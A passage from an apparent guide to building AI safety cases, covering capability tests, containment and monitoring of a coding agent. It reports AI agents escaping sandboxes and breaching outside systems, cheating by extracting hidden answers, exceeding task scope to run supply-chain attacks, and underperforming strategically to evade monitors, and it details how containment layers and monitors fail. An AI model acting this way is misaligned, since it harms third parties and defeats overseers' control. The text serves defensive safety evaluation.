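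Those numbers are already out of date, because on 1 December AISI announced that two models had solved a much harder range called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Nobody planted a route for the attacker to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

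Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists four limits of the result. The models ran without their safeguards, no security team was watching, one of Windows' stronger protections was off, and a router mistake let the models reach internal services more easily than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, added that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. These limits matter for estimating the chance of a successful attack in the real world, but they do little to support a claim of inability, because that claim has to hold without safeguards.

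The template therefore fails at its last step for a model of this class. The apprentice threshold was the first to fail. Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its own capture-the-flag tests because they had become saturated, meaning that top models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

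### Where inability survives

In biology, OpenAI still argues that Astra falls below a capability threshold, but only the upper one, Critical. It treats Astra as High, which means the model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, also separate known weapons from new ones.

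OpenAI's case that Astra falls short of Critical rests on four tests of biological prediction, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. On one it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests use unpublished laboratory data or sequences withheld from the model, so Astra can't have just memorised the answers. The thresholds are less firm. OpenAI says they were difficult to set for the three newest tests, and it chose preliminary values after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The argument therefore depends on what those experts think a dangerous score would be, and a reviewer should ask to see their reasons and how widely they disagreed.

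When a developer can no longer argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, this module's evaluations can instead measure how well safeguards hold against it. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, for example, has 22 challenges based on the kinds of components used to contain an agent, such as file parsers and proxies that filter outgoing traffic. Astra broke 10 of them, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol broke 1. OpenAI does not rely on any of these components alone to contain a model. Still, the author of a containment module should assume that a single layer of this kind, which might have held GPT-5.6 Sol, would fail against Astra about half the time.

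### Zero successes in fifty trials

The invented company would like to keep one inability claim. It wants to say that its coding agent can't get from its workspace to the server that signs finished software, since an agent that reached it could put a hidden flaw in front of every customer. The testers build a copy of the internal network and let the agent try 50 times. Before they start, they agree to call the agent unable if they can be 95% confident that it succeeds in fewer than 10% of tries, and to leave the remainder to the safeguards. The agent fails every time. (All of these numbers are illustrative.)

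Fifty failures don't mean a success rate of zero. If the true rate is *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

So the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5.8%, which is under the agreed 10%. When there are no successes in *n* trials, 3/*n* roughly approximates this upper bound, which gives 6% here.

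That result is too weak on its own to support the company's top claim, that fewer than 1 in 100 harmful attempts succeed. If all of the assumed 100 attempts a year targeted the signing server, a 5.8% success rate would mean nearly six serious incidents a year. To get the bound below 1% on inability alone, the testers would need 299 trials without a success, and about 3,000 to get it below 0.1%. Showing that the agent probably can't do this often therefore takes far fewer trials than showing that it can't do it at all.

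The bound also accounts only for chance variation between tries. Fifty tries on one copy of one network are weak evidence about how the agent would do on a different network, and if the same misleading error message defeats the agent each time, the tries aren't really independent. Most importantly, the formula assumes that the agent performed as well as it could.

### Getting the best performance

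A model may fail a capability test because it refuses to answer. The Astra system card describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on biological knowledge, with a threshold of 80%, the score of the experts' consensus answers. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%, which implies 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Counting refusals as correct overstates the model's skill a little, but a claim that the model lacks a capability should hold even under that scoring. For a cleaner measurement, OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse.

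Agents also run out of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, because testers usually cap the number. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. Earlier in the year, AISI had based a trend estimate on a cap of 2.5 million tokens, under which the median run would have ended with about 3% of the work done and been scored as a failure. The whole run cost $168, so expense is a weak reason for a low cap. AISI ran Mythos Preview with a cap of 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached the cap.

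Goemans and colleagues expect testers to keep revising the model's tools, prompts and extra training on practice tasks until it no longer fails for trivial reasons and further effort brings little improvement. They expect less effort for a test of what a novice could do with the model than for a test of what a hostile state could do. The more demanding standard seems right for an agent that might work against its own company, because the company can't assume that the agent would use its skills less effectively than a tester could.

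At the invented company, a reviewer reads the transcripts of the 50 failures and finds that the agent declined to continue in some and hit the token limit in many others. The testers switch to a helpful-only version, raise the limit and add a debugger. This time the agent reaches the copied signing server in 6 of 50 tries, or 12%, with an upper 95% bound of about 22%, so the company withdraws the inability claim.

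Pooling the results to get 6 in 100, or 6%, would be a mistake because the first 50 tries measured an agent working below its full ability, and including them dilutes the better measurement. Whoever writes the containment and control modules now has to assume that the agent can reach the signing server if nothing outside the agent stops it.

### Safety margins

Even good elicitation establishes only a lower bound on what a model might do. OpenAI describes its evaluations this way, and AISI expects that the Astra models can do more than it saw. A safety margin allows for this. The developer sets its alert threshold below the capability level it is worried about, so that a hidden skill or an improvement before the next test doesn't take the model past that level unnoticed.

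The right margin depends on the pace of progress, which has been hard to estimate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model can complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks completed 80% of the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. A company that retests every six months would allow for growth by a factor of 1.7 if it assumed a doubling time of eight months, and 2.4 if it assumed 4.7 months.

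A trend also doesn't protect against a sudden jump in capability. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, so there was no intermediate model whose partial success could have served as a warning. Tests that give credit for partial progress help somewhat. The testers at the invented company could record how far along the route the agent gets in each run, and treat an agent that reaches the last barrier but can't get past it very differently from one that never leaves its workspace.

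### Underperforming on purpose

The agent might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, for example because it expects the company to restrict or retrain a model that scores too well. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that the frontier models of the day were very unlikely to be capable of this. That reassurance no longer holds for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model could underperform strategically without being caught in tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag when instructed to, but OpenAI does not report that it does so of its own accord.

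The main defence against a model hiding a skill is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task done well. Because this training rewards right answers, it should make the skill hard to keep hidden. Goemans and colleagues note that it may fail if the examples are poor or if the model has its own way of doing the task that the examples don't cover. The invented company can try fine-tuning on its own model, but a company that rents a model may not have the access to do so.

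Sandbagging threatens only the module's conclusion that a model lacks a capability, because a model can pretend to be weaker than it is but can't genuinely break into a system without the skill to do so. Once the company accepts that its agent can reach the signing server, sandbagging is less of a concern, though the agent might still be hiding that it can get there quickly or without being detected.

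A model also has to notice that it is being tested before it can behave differently, and current agents notice a lot about their surroundings. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out AISI's name, the identity of one of its human operators and a timeline of some of the research. Testers can make the setting more realistic by using real code, real-looking accounts and the company's own file-naming conventions. But probably nobody can make a test undetectable to a model that is better at computer forensics than the test's builders.

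### Cheating, and three answers from METR

Cheating raises a model's score, unlike sandbagging, which lowers it. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal, and every model it tested in its cyber evaluations attempted this at least sometimes, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon it measured for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

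| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

The interval in the middle row runs from under two working days to more than five years of full-time work. It is so wide because discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks, which are the informative ones. METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend. The conclusion may well be right, but a safety case that cites it should present it as the judgement of experienced testers, because the measurement failed.

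An author should choose among the three rows based on the harm. If the claim is that the agent can't carry out a month-long software project by itself, a run in which it copied the answer doesn't count as a success. One harm on the invented company's list is that the agent bypasses a restriction to finish a task. For that harm, the runs with cheating are the testers' best evidence and shouldn't be discarded.

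GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour also somewhat reassured METR, because OpenAI's practices had brought it to light. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less. Such a model could be better behaved, or it could have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think a traditional pre-release test can show which is true, and wants deep access to the developer's internal systems.

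### Testing people instead of the model

Scores on biology questions don't show whether a novice with a chatbot could do laboratory work. A randomized trial can test this directly, and Hong and colleagues published one in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet, and both groups attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

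With so few finishers in either group, the trial could have detected only a large effect, so it doesn't prove that the models don't help. The percentages correspond to about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, and a difference of one person is noise. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI access runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and an effect at the favourable end would nearly double the success rate.

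The trial can support the narrower claim that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to finish this sequence. That is still useful, because it is evidence against treating a high score on a written test as practical ability. The trial can't support an inability claim for Astra, which is more than a year newer, or for any model used by a trained biologist. OpenAI seems to take a similar view. It treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, based on three of four written tests, while acknowledging that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

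Trials like this one are slow and expensive, so developers have usually replaced the tested models by the time results are available. Until someone solves this problem, the laboratory evidence will usually be better than the written test but less current.

### What a model can do and what it will do

The evaluations discussed so far concern capability. Propensity is how often a model does the harmful thing when nobody has asked it to. Some tests mix the two, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes one from AISI. AISI had recently found agents acting outside the test in one of its evaluations, so it built simulations to look for similar behaviour. AISI gave Astra a security task with a limited scope. In 29.2% of runs, Astra exceeded that scope and completed a simulated supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips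 harmful code into software that other people install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

A model must be both willing and able to complete an attack. GPT-5.5 may have completed none because it kept to the rules or because it tried and lacked the skill, and the completion rate alone can't distinguish these. AISI had also turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and it names the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as permission.

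OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In a simulation based on the hardest tasks of a cyber evaluation, OpenAI left tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol went for them in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Both results may be correct. OpenAI had worked hard on this kind of restraint, and its simulation drew on an incident it already knew about, while AISI's scenario was different enough to bring out other behavior. For a safety case, this means that a propensity figure applies to the situation in which it was measured and is a poor guide to behavior in others.

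For the coding agent, this means keeping two numbers separate. The 12% success rate on the copied signing server is a capability result needed for the control evaluation. The assumed attempt rate of 1 session in 10,000 depends partly on propensity. The 29.2% figure is not a substitute for that rate, because it comes from scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour. But a company whose agent had behaved like Astra in such a test would have good reason to doubt the assumed rate.

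### What outside testers supply

Outside groups can help a developer with this work. AISI contributes ranges, published methods and experience with many developers' models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models in cyber, chemical-biological and other fields that matter to national security. The two also work together, and their most recent published collaboration covers the cyber skills of the open-weight model Kimi K3. METR measures how models perform on long tasks, and specialist groups such as Irregular and SecureBio each test for a single kind of harm.

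Outside evaluators are most useful when they keep testing after an insider would have stopped. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's team found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The team at first thought the product's defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. If the team had written its report before trying this, it would have wrongly recorded that attackers could not use the flaws.

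Two other sources can help a developer show that it tested a model properly, but not what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, publishes guidance on how to run and report evaluations. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to evaluate their most capable models for systemic risks and to document what they find.

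Evaluators also vary in how independent they are from the developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, and that the public shouldn't treat the exercise as formal oversight. A safety case should state such terms next to the result.

Outside testers don't establish that their results apply to a particular deployment. A range result applies to one version of a model, with a given set of tools and a given budget, on an artificial network. The developer still has to argue that the version in use is the same or no stronger, that the tasks resemble the harms on its own list, and that the threshold is far enough below the point where those harms become likely. The invented company doesn't have even an outside result to start from, because nobody outside it has tested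 its model. It could hire a specialist to repeat the 50 tries on the copied network. The specialist would need the helpful-only version and the full transcripts, including those of the first 50 failures.

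## Containment

The containment module has to show that the model can't read, alter or contact anything outside a specified boundary, and that no single compromise opens the boundary. At the invented company, it has to show that the coding agent can't reach the server that signs finished software. The agent reached a copy of that server in 12% of tries (illustrative, like all the company's numbers).

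A permitted service may have permissions of its own, so a list of permitted services doesn't settle where the boundary is. The author therefore draws a map of components, with an arrow from one to another wherever the first can send the second a request or leave a file that the second will read. The first half of the claim is that no path of arrows from the agent's workspace leads to anything off the list. The second half is that the agent still couldn't get out if it took complete control of any one component. To check this, the author takes each component in turn and adds every arrow that such control would create. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the same aim for the company's research networks, where one compromised workload or supporting service should not by itself open a way to the internet or to other internal networks.

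Restrictions in the agent's instructions don't count as part of the boundary. SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* quotes Amazon engineer Eric Brandwine, who expects a goal-seeking system to take any path that achieves its objective, including unintended ones. He concludes that the boundary has to be in the infrastructure, where the agent's reasoning can't override it.

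The code the agent proposes has to leave the containment boundary, because engineers run it on their own machines and later ship it to customers. Containment can't remove a hidden flaw from code that an engineer accepts. The containment module should therefore list this code as an output and leave its inspection to the monitor and the human reviewers.

### Guarding actions and guarding weights

Developers often discuss containment together with the protection of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it listed isolated test environments and restricted network access alongside weight protection and encryption as new security controls.

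Protecting the weights and containing the agent need separate claims because a thief starts outside the system and wants to take the weights out, while a contained agent starts inside with permission to run commands. Encrypting the stored weights does not stop an agent from deleting a database. A company that rents its model has no weights to guard but still has to contain the agent.

Some measures, such as limiting outgoing traffic, slow both a thief and an escaping agent. A model that tried to copy its own weights to another computer would be both. The invented company can make this copying harder by running the model on different machines from the ones that execute its commands. An agent that gets out of its sandbox would then still have to break into another system to reach the weights.

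RAND, an American research organisation, published the best-known scale for weight security in 2024. It has five levels, each defined by the attacker it should withstand, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Level 3 includes insiders, and a coding agent resembles an insider in having an account and a legitimate reason to be on the network, so a company at level 3 has probably done some of the work of containment. But the level concerns stolen weights, and a reviewer can't infer from it that an agent is unable to reach the signing server.

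### The layers

OpenAI rebuilt much of its research infrastructure after the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's posts from August to November 2026 describe most of the layers that a containment module can use.

| Layer | What it guarantees while it holds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted privileges | The agent's commands can use only the files, tools and system functions its account allows. | Misuse of anything the account does allow |
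| Virtual machine | An agent that takes over the operating system inside the machine doesn't control the computer underneath. | Everything the machine can reach over the network |
| Network and cloud perimeter | No machine in the cluster has a route to the internet, even if the agent controls it. | Other systems inside the perimeter |
| Removal of shared services | Separate sandboxes have no common place to exchange messages, and no common target. | Services that nobody recognised as shared |
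| Short-lived credentials | A copied password or key soon stops working. | Damage done before it expires |
| Tamper-proof logs | Nobody can alter or erase an action after the system has logged it. | Actions that never reached the log |

The strength of a sandbox depends most on whether it is a container or a virtual machine. Many coding agents run in containers, which separate programs from one another but let them share the kernel, the core of the operating system. One flaw in the kernel can therefore compromise every container on the computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An agent that has taken over the inner kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor to escape. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Britain's National Cyber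 Security Centre that hypervisor isolation is the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. Large providers of AI models usually have isolation of about this strength, but much open-source agent software relies on ordinary containers because they are faster and more compatible.

A virtual machine isn't enough on its own to contain an agent. OpenAI reported in October that its red-teaming agents had found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate across tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The perimeter should therefore leave an agent no route to the outside, even if the agent controls a whole computer in the cluster.

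Software outside the sandbox also needs protection if it reads what the agent produces, for example to display its files or parse its commands, because an attacker may have written that text. Since August, OpenAI has required stronger isolation for such software too, when a model's output could compromise it. The invented company's first map left out the web page where engineers view the agent's proposed changes. The page needs to be added to the map because it runs in the browser of somebody with far more permissions than the agent.

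Removing shared services has larger drawbacks than it may seem to. Teams share a package store or build system because running one is cheaper than running 50, and agents work faster when they can reuse each other's downloads. The invented company keeps one package store but makes it read-only for the agents, and a separate process adds the packages. The agents can then no longer use the store to leave each other messages, although a flaw in its software would still expose every session.

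OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it isn't using them. The usual replacement is a credential issued for one task. The coding agent might get a key that opens one branch of one code repository for 30 minutes. An agent can do a great deal in 30 minutes, so the key's narrow scope protects the company more than its time limit does. The agent must also have no access to the service that issues new keys.

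Without logs, the company may not learn of an escape, although logs don't prevent one. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage for the transcripts of agents' work, to make investigations reliable and prevent accidental edits.

### Working from a stored copy of the web

By November, OpenAI had concluded that frontier models should train without live internet access. It cited the current state of alignment research, monitoring and the internet's security. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models browse a stored version of the web instead.

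A stored copy of the web is a good containment measure only if nothing the agent does can trigger a connection to the live internet. If the store fetches a missing page whenever an agent asks for it, the request carries information out. The store should also keep no record of one agent's visit that another agent could read. OpenAI's September guidelines call for developers to red-team every service a model could touch during training, and give the internet cache as the example.

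For the coding agent, the stored web would be a copy of the approved packages and their documentation. The copy goes out of date, which is tolerable for documentation but dangerous for software, because old packages contain flaws that their makers have since fixed. The security team therefore has to refresh the copy on a schedule and check what comes in. The map should include each refresh, because it briefly opens the boundary.

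Many deployed agents can't work offline. An agent that books travel or answers customers needs live services, and OpenAI's staff use models that can reach the internet. A containment module written for training therefore can't be reused for deployment, even if the model is the same.

### Boundaries that broke and boundaries that were missing

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models left the environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not intend the attack, which it calls a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

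Two earlier events could have served as warnings. In May the agents used a shared internal service to communicate with each other in ways OpenAI didn't expect, and in early July they compromised that service and caused an outage. The agents then escaped through the same service, using a different flaw that nobody had known about. Repairing a single flaw after such a warning is not enough. A containment module should also address why the agents can reach the service at all and what would happen if they took it over.

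OpenAI's first disclosure described the environment as "highly isolated", since the agents' only permitted network access was to install software packages through that internal service. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, disagrees in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. He sees a plain design failure, because every agent could reach one shared component that had network access. He says security engineers build sandboxes on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get through, and that OpenAI had not. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an environment can have very few openings and still have one that gives broad access. Horatau's point is more useful for a safety case, because counting the openings tells a reviewer little about safety until someone has traced where each one leads.

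In this case, the agents broke through a boundary between them and the internet. In other incidents that year, there was no such boundary. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, in environments that a contractor had misconfigured. AISI reviewed 122 runs with internet access enabled and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them (about 8%). Meta and Google had similar cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the disclosures after July as a wave. It also reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that figure.

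Showing that a boundary is in place takes different evidence from showing that it is strong. Hundreds of red-team attempts on the intended environment offer no protection if the run takes place in another environment with internet access. Before each session, a small program inside the coding agent's sandbox can try to contact ten forbidden addresses and block the session from starting if it reaches any of them. The company can run this check a million times a year. It would catch a forgotten setting but not an undiscovered flaw, and a check made only at the start would miss a setting that changes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a misconfiguration let a model in training reach the live internet in September, even after OpenAI's rebuilding.

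Using contractors makes this kind of mistake more likely, because the developer knows the model and the contractor knows the environment. One contractor's error can also affect several tests. After incidents in outside testers' environments, OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on the scope of such tests, how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects from testers on isolation and credentials. A safety case that relies on outside testing should include these terms and the name of the person who confirms before each run that the internet is off.

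### What outside frameworks test

SandboxEscapeBench, by Marchand and colleagues, most of them at AISI, is the published benchmark closest to this module. It has 18 tasks, each with one planted weakness of a documented kind. Four tasks concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that runs a single container, and six the kernel. The model gets a command line inside the container and is told to get out, but it isn't told which weakness is there. It succeeds if it reads a secret string stored outside the container. The container runs inside a virtual machine with no known weakness, so a model that succeeds is still confined to the virtual machine.

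Marchand and colleagues first gave each model five tries per task with up to 2.5 million tokens. The leading models did well on weaknesses that an expert would exploit within half an hour, many of which are ordinary configuration mistakes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of tries at the middle of five difficulty levels, and no model escaped at the top two. They then tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once.

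In all 14 of the individual runs that Mythos Preview failed, the model had damaged the sandbox and the sandbox had stopped responding. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent from acting. OpenAI's experience gives some reason to doubt this, since its agents caused an outage in early July and still broke out later that month. The invented company therefore treats every crashed sandbox as a possible escape attempt until someone has read the transcript.

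A low score on this benchmark is evidence that the model couldn't exploit a set of known weaknesses with a given number of tokens. It isn't evidence that the company's own sandbox is sound, because the benchmark supplies the sandbox. Marchand and colleagues leave out hypervisor flaws, newly discovered flaws and attempts to persuade a human operator, and nobody monitors the agent during the test. A model can also score low because it stops early. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of tries, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5, but in 92% of its failures it stopped working before its tokens ran out. Now that one model has solved every task, the benchmark can hardly support a claim that the best current models are unable to escape, but it is still useful for stress-testing a configuration.

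Other benchmarks with similar names measure different things. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) puts SandboxEscapeBench in a group of six papers on escape and adversarial testing. RedCode, in the same group, uses more than 4,000 cases to test whether an agent will run or write code already known to be risky. SandboxEval checks the test software for leaked data, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. SandboxEval's approach is closer to what a containment module requires, because it tests the boundary instead of the model.

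AISI also published a sandboxing toolkit for agent evaluations in August 2025. It covers host isolation and network isolation, which a designer has to decide on separately. A developer who follows it has evidence that the sandbox was designed carefully, but has no measured escape rate.

The American standards agency NIST has a much longer catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, written for information systems in general. It includes least privilege (giving each account only the permissions it needs) and protection of network boundaries and audit records. Assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the controls. A good assessment shows that the controls exist and work as specified, which would have helped in every case where somebody left internet access on. It doesn't show that the controls would stop an agent with Astra's skill at finding new flaws. In August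 2025 NIST proposed adapted sets of these controls for AI systems, including agents.

No accepted standard specifies how strong containment has to be for a model of a given capability. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) aims to develop best practice with industry that could later inform formal standards, but AISI says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. The invented company therefore has to decide how strong its containment should be and defend that decision to its reviewer, who can't simply check for a certificate.

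### Three hundred failed escapes

The company now tests its own sandbox. The red team gives a helpful-only version of the agent a full map of the network, a debugger and a generous token limit, and tells it to reach anything not on the list. The map matters because Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about twice as often on the hard tasks of SandboxEscapeBench when Marchand and colleagues told it which weakness to look for. The agent does not escape the sandbox in any of 300 attempts.

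The method from the capability module gives the upper 95% bound on the escape rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

The true rate may be zero, but the test can't exclude 1%. The company assumes 100 harmful attempts a year. If all of them were attempts to escape, the expected number of escapes would be

100 × 1% = 1 a year

An escape doesn't always lead to a serious incident, and an engineer who wants malware doesn't need the model to escape. But the top claim allows fewer than one serious incident a year from all causes, and on the cautious reading, escapes alone would reach that limit.

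More attempts improve the bound slowly. To show a rate below 1 in 2,000, which would leave about a 5% chance of an incident in any year, the red team would need roughly 6,000 attempts without an escape. Many runs of SandboxEscapeBench cost about $1, so 6,000 short attempts would cost about $6,000. The long run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, and 6,000 attempts at that price would cost about $1 million. Showing that the rate is below the limit for catastrophes, one success in a billion attempts, would take about three billion attempts without an escape.

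Attempts in which the agent refused or gave up early don't belong among the 300. The company also can't patch the sandbox after each escape, start again and report only the round with no escapes. If the patches achieve nothing and the true escape rate stays at 1%, a round of 300 attempts has about a 5% chance of producing no escapes, and the chance of at least one such round in ten is about 40%. The safety case should report every round and what changed between them.

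A more serious problem with treating escapes like rolls of a die is that an undiscovered flaw causes no escapes until an agent finds it. After that, it may work every time, especially if agents can tell each other about it. The 300 attempts measure how hard the flaws are for this version of the agent to find, and a more capable version could go from no escapes to many. This happened on the hardest tasks of SandboxEscapeBench with Mythos Preview, though it also had 40 times as many tokens as the first models.

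### Arguing from the design

An argument from design can cover flaws that nobody has found. For example, the author assumes that the package store has a flaw and that the agent now controls the store, then works out what the agent could reach from there. The invented company's map has 12 components, so 12 such checks cover every compromise of a single component, whatever the cause. No number of red-team attempts can do that, because the agent tries only the routes it thinks of.

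At the invented company, the checks reveal a route that was not found in any of the 300 attempts. The agent can write to a code repository, the build system reads that repository and runs the scripts it finds there, and the build system can contact the signing server. Each connection looked harmless by itself, and each component was working as intended. The company now builds unapproved code on separate machines with no connection to the signing server, and two engineers must approve a change before it reaches the main build system. It then repeats the red-team test, because the earlier result applied to the system before these changes.

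The design also determines what the company can conclude from testing its layers one at a time. The red team can start the agent inside the virtual machine and ask it to get out, then start it on the host computer and ask it to cross the perimeter. If it fails all 300 attempts at each layer, its success rate against each is below about 1%. If the layers fail independently, the rate for getting through both is below about 1 in 10,000, or one escape in 100 years at 100 attempts a year. These tests can't establish that the layers fail independently, so the safety case has to show that they run different software, under different administrators and different credentials, and that controlling one doesn't help the agent get through the other. OpenAI's technical report similarly concludes from July's events that security controls must be robust and independent of one another.

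A design argument fails if it describes the system incorrectly. For example, someone may have left a port open for debugging, or a supplier's update may have turned on a feature that connects to the supplier's servers. Marchand and colleagues set out to build a benchmark sandbox with exactly one weakness, but found four ways out that they had not planned. Red-teaming is good at finding such errors because the agent attacks the system as it actually is. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously attack its research environment, which keeps the test up to date as the models and the configuration change. Using the strongest available models is sensible because a weaker attacker would make the boundary look more secure than it is. The exercise also needs containment, so the September guidelines require a safety analysis before a model still in training takes part.

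The company's module therefore rests on the 12 checks and the 300 attempts against the rebuilt system. It does not cover two components failing at once, which would let the agent out in nine of the 66 possible pairs. The company could add another layer for some of the nine, but for the rest it depends on somebody noticing the first compromise before the agent manages the second.

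## Monitor coverage

The company can stop a compromise only if a working monitor sees the activity and flags the harmful part, and a person or an automatic switch then stops the agent before it does damage. The monitor-coverage module must quantify each of these steps. At the invented company, the monitor is a second model that reads the coding agent's commands and written reasoning. It is also the main safeguard against two harms that containment does little to prevent, which are an engineer asking for malware and a hidden flaw in code that an engineer accepts.

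### Four figures

The module needs four figures. Coverage is how much of the relevant activity a working monitor sees, and recall is how much of the harm in that activity it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags. Response time runs from the harmful step to the moment the agent stops, and it enters the arithmetic as the share of flagged events that somebody stops before they do harm.

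Suppose the company measures 99.9% coverage, 90% recall and 95% timely response (illustrative, like all its numbers). The share of harmful events that the monitor stops is then

0.999 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.85

and about 15 of the assumed 100 harmful attempts a year get past it. At 90% coverage, with the other two figures unchanged, the share is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77, and 23 get past.

The share of attempts a monitor stops can't be larger than its coverage, its recall or the share of detections that get a response in time, so near-perfect coverage doesn't make up for missed events. With full coverage and an instant response, a monitor with 90% recall would still let 10 in 100 attempts through. The top claim requires the safeguards together to stop more than 99 in 100. If the monitor stops 85 in 100, the other safeguards have to stop more than 14 of the 15 that get past it.

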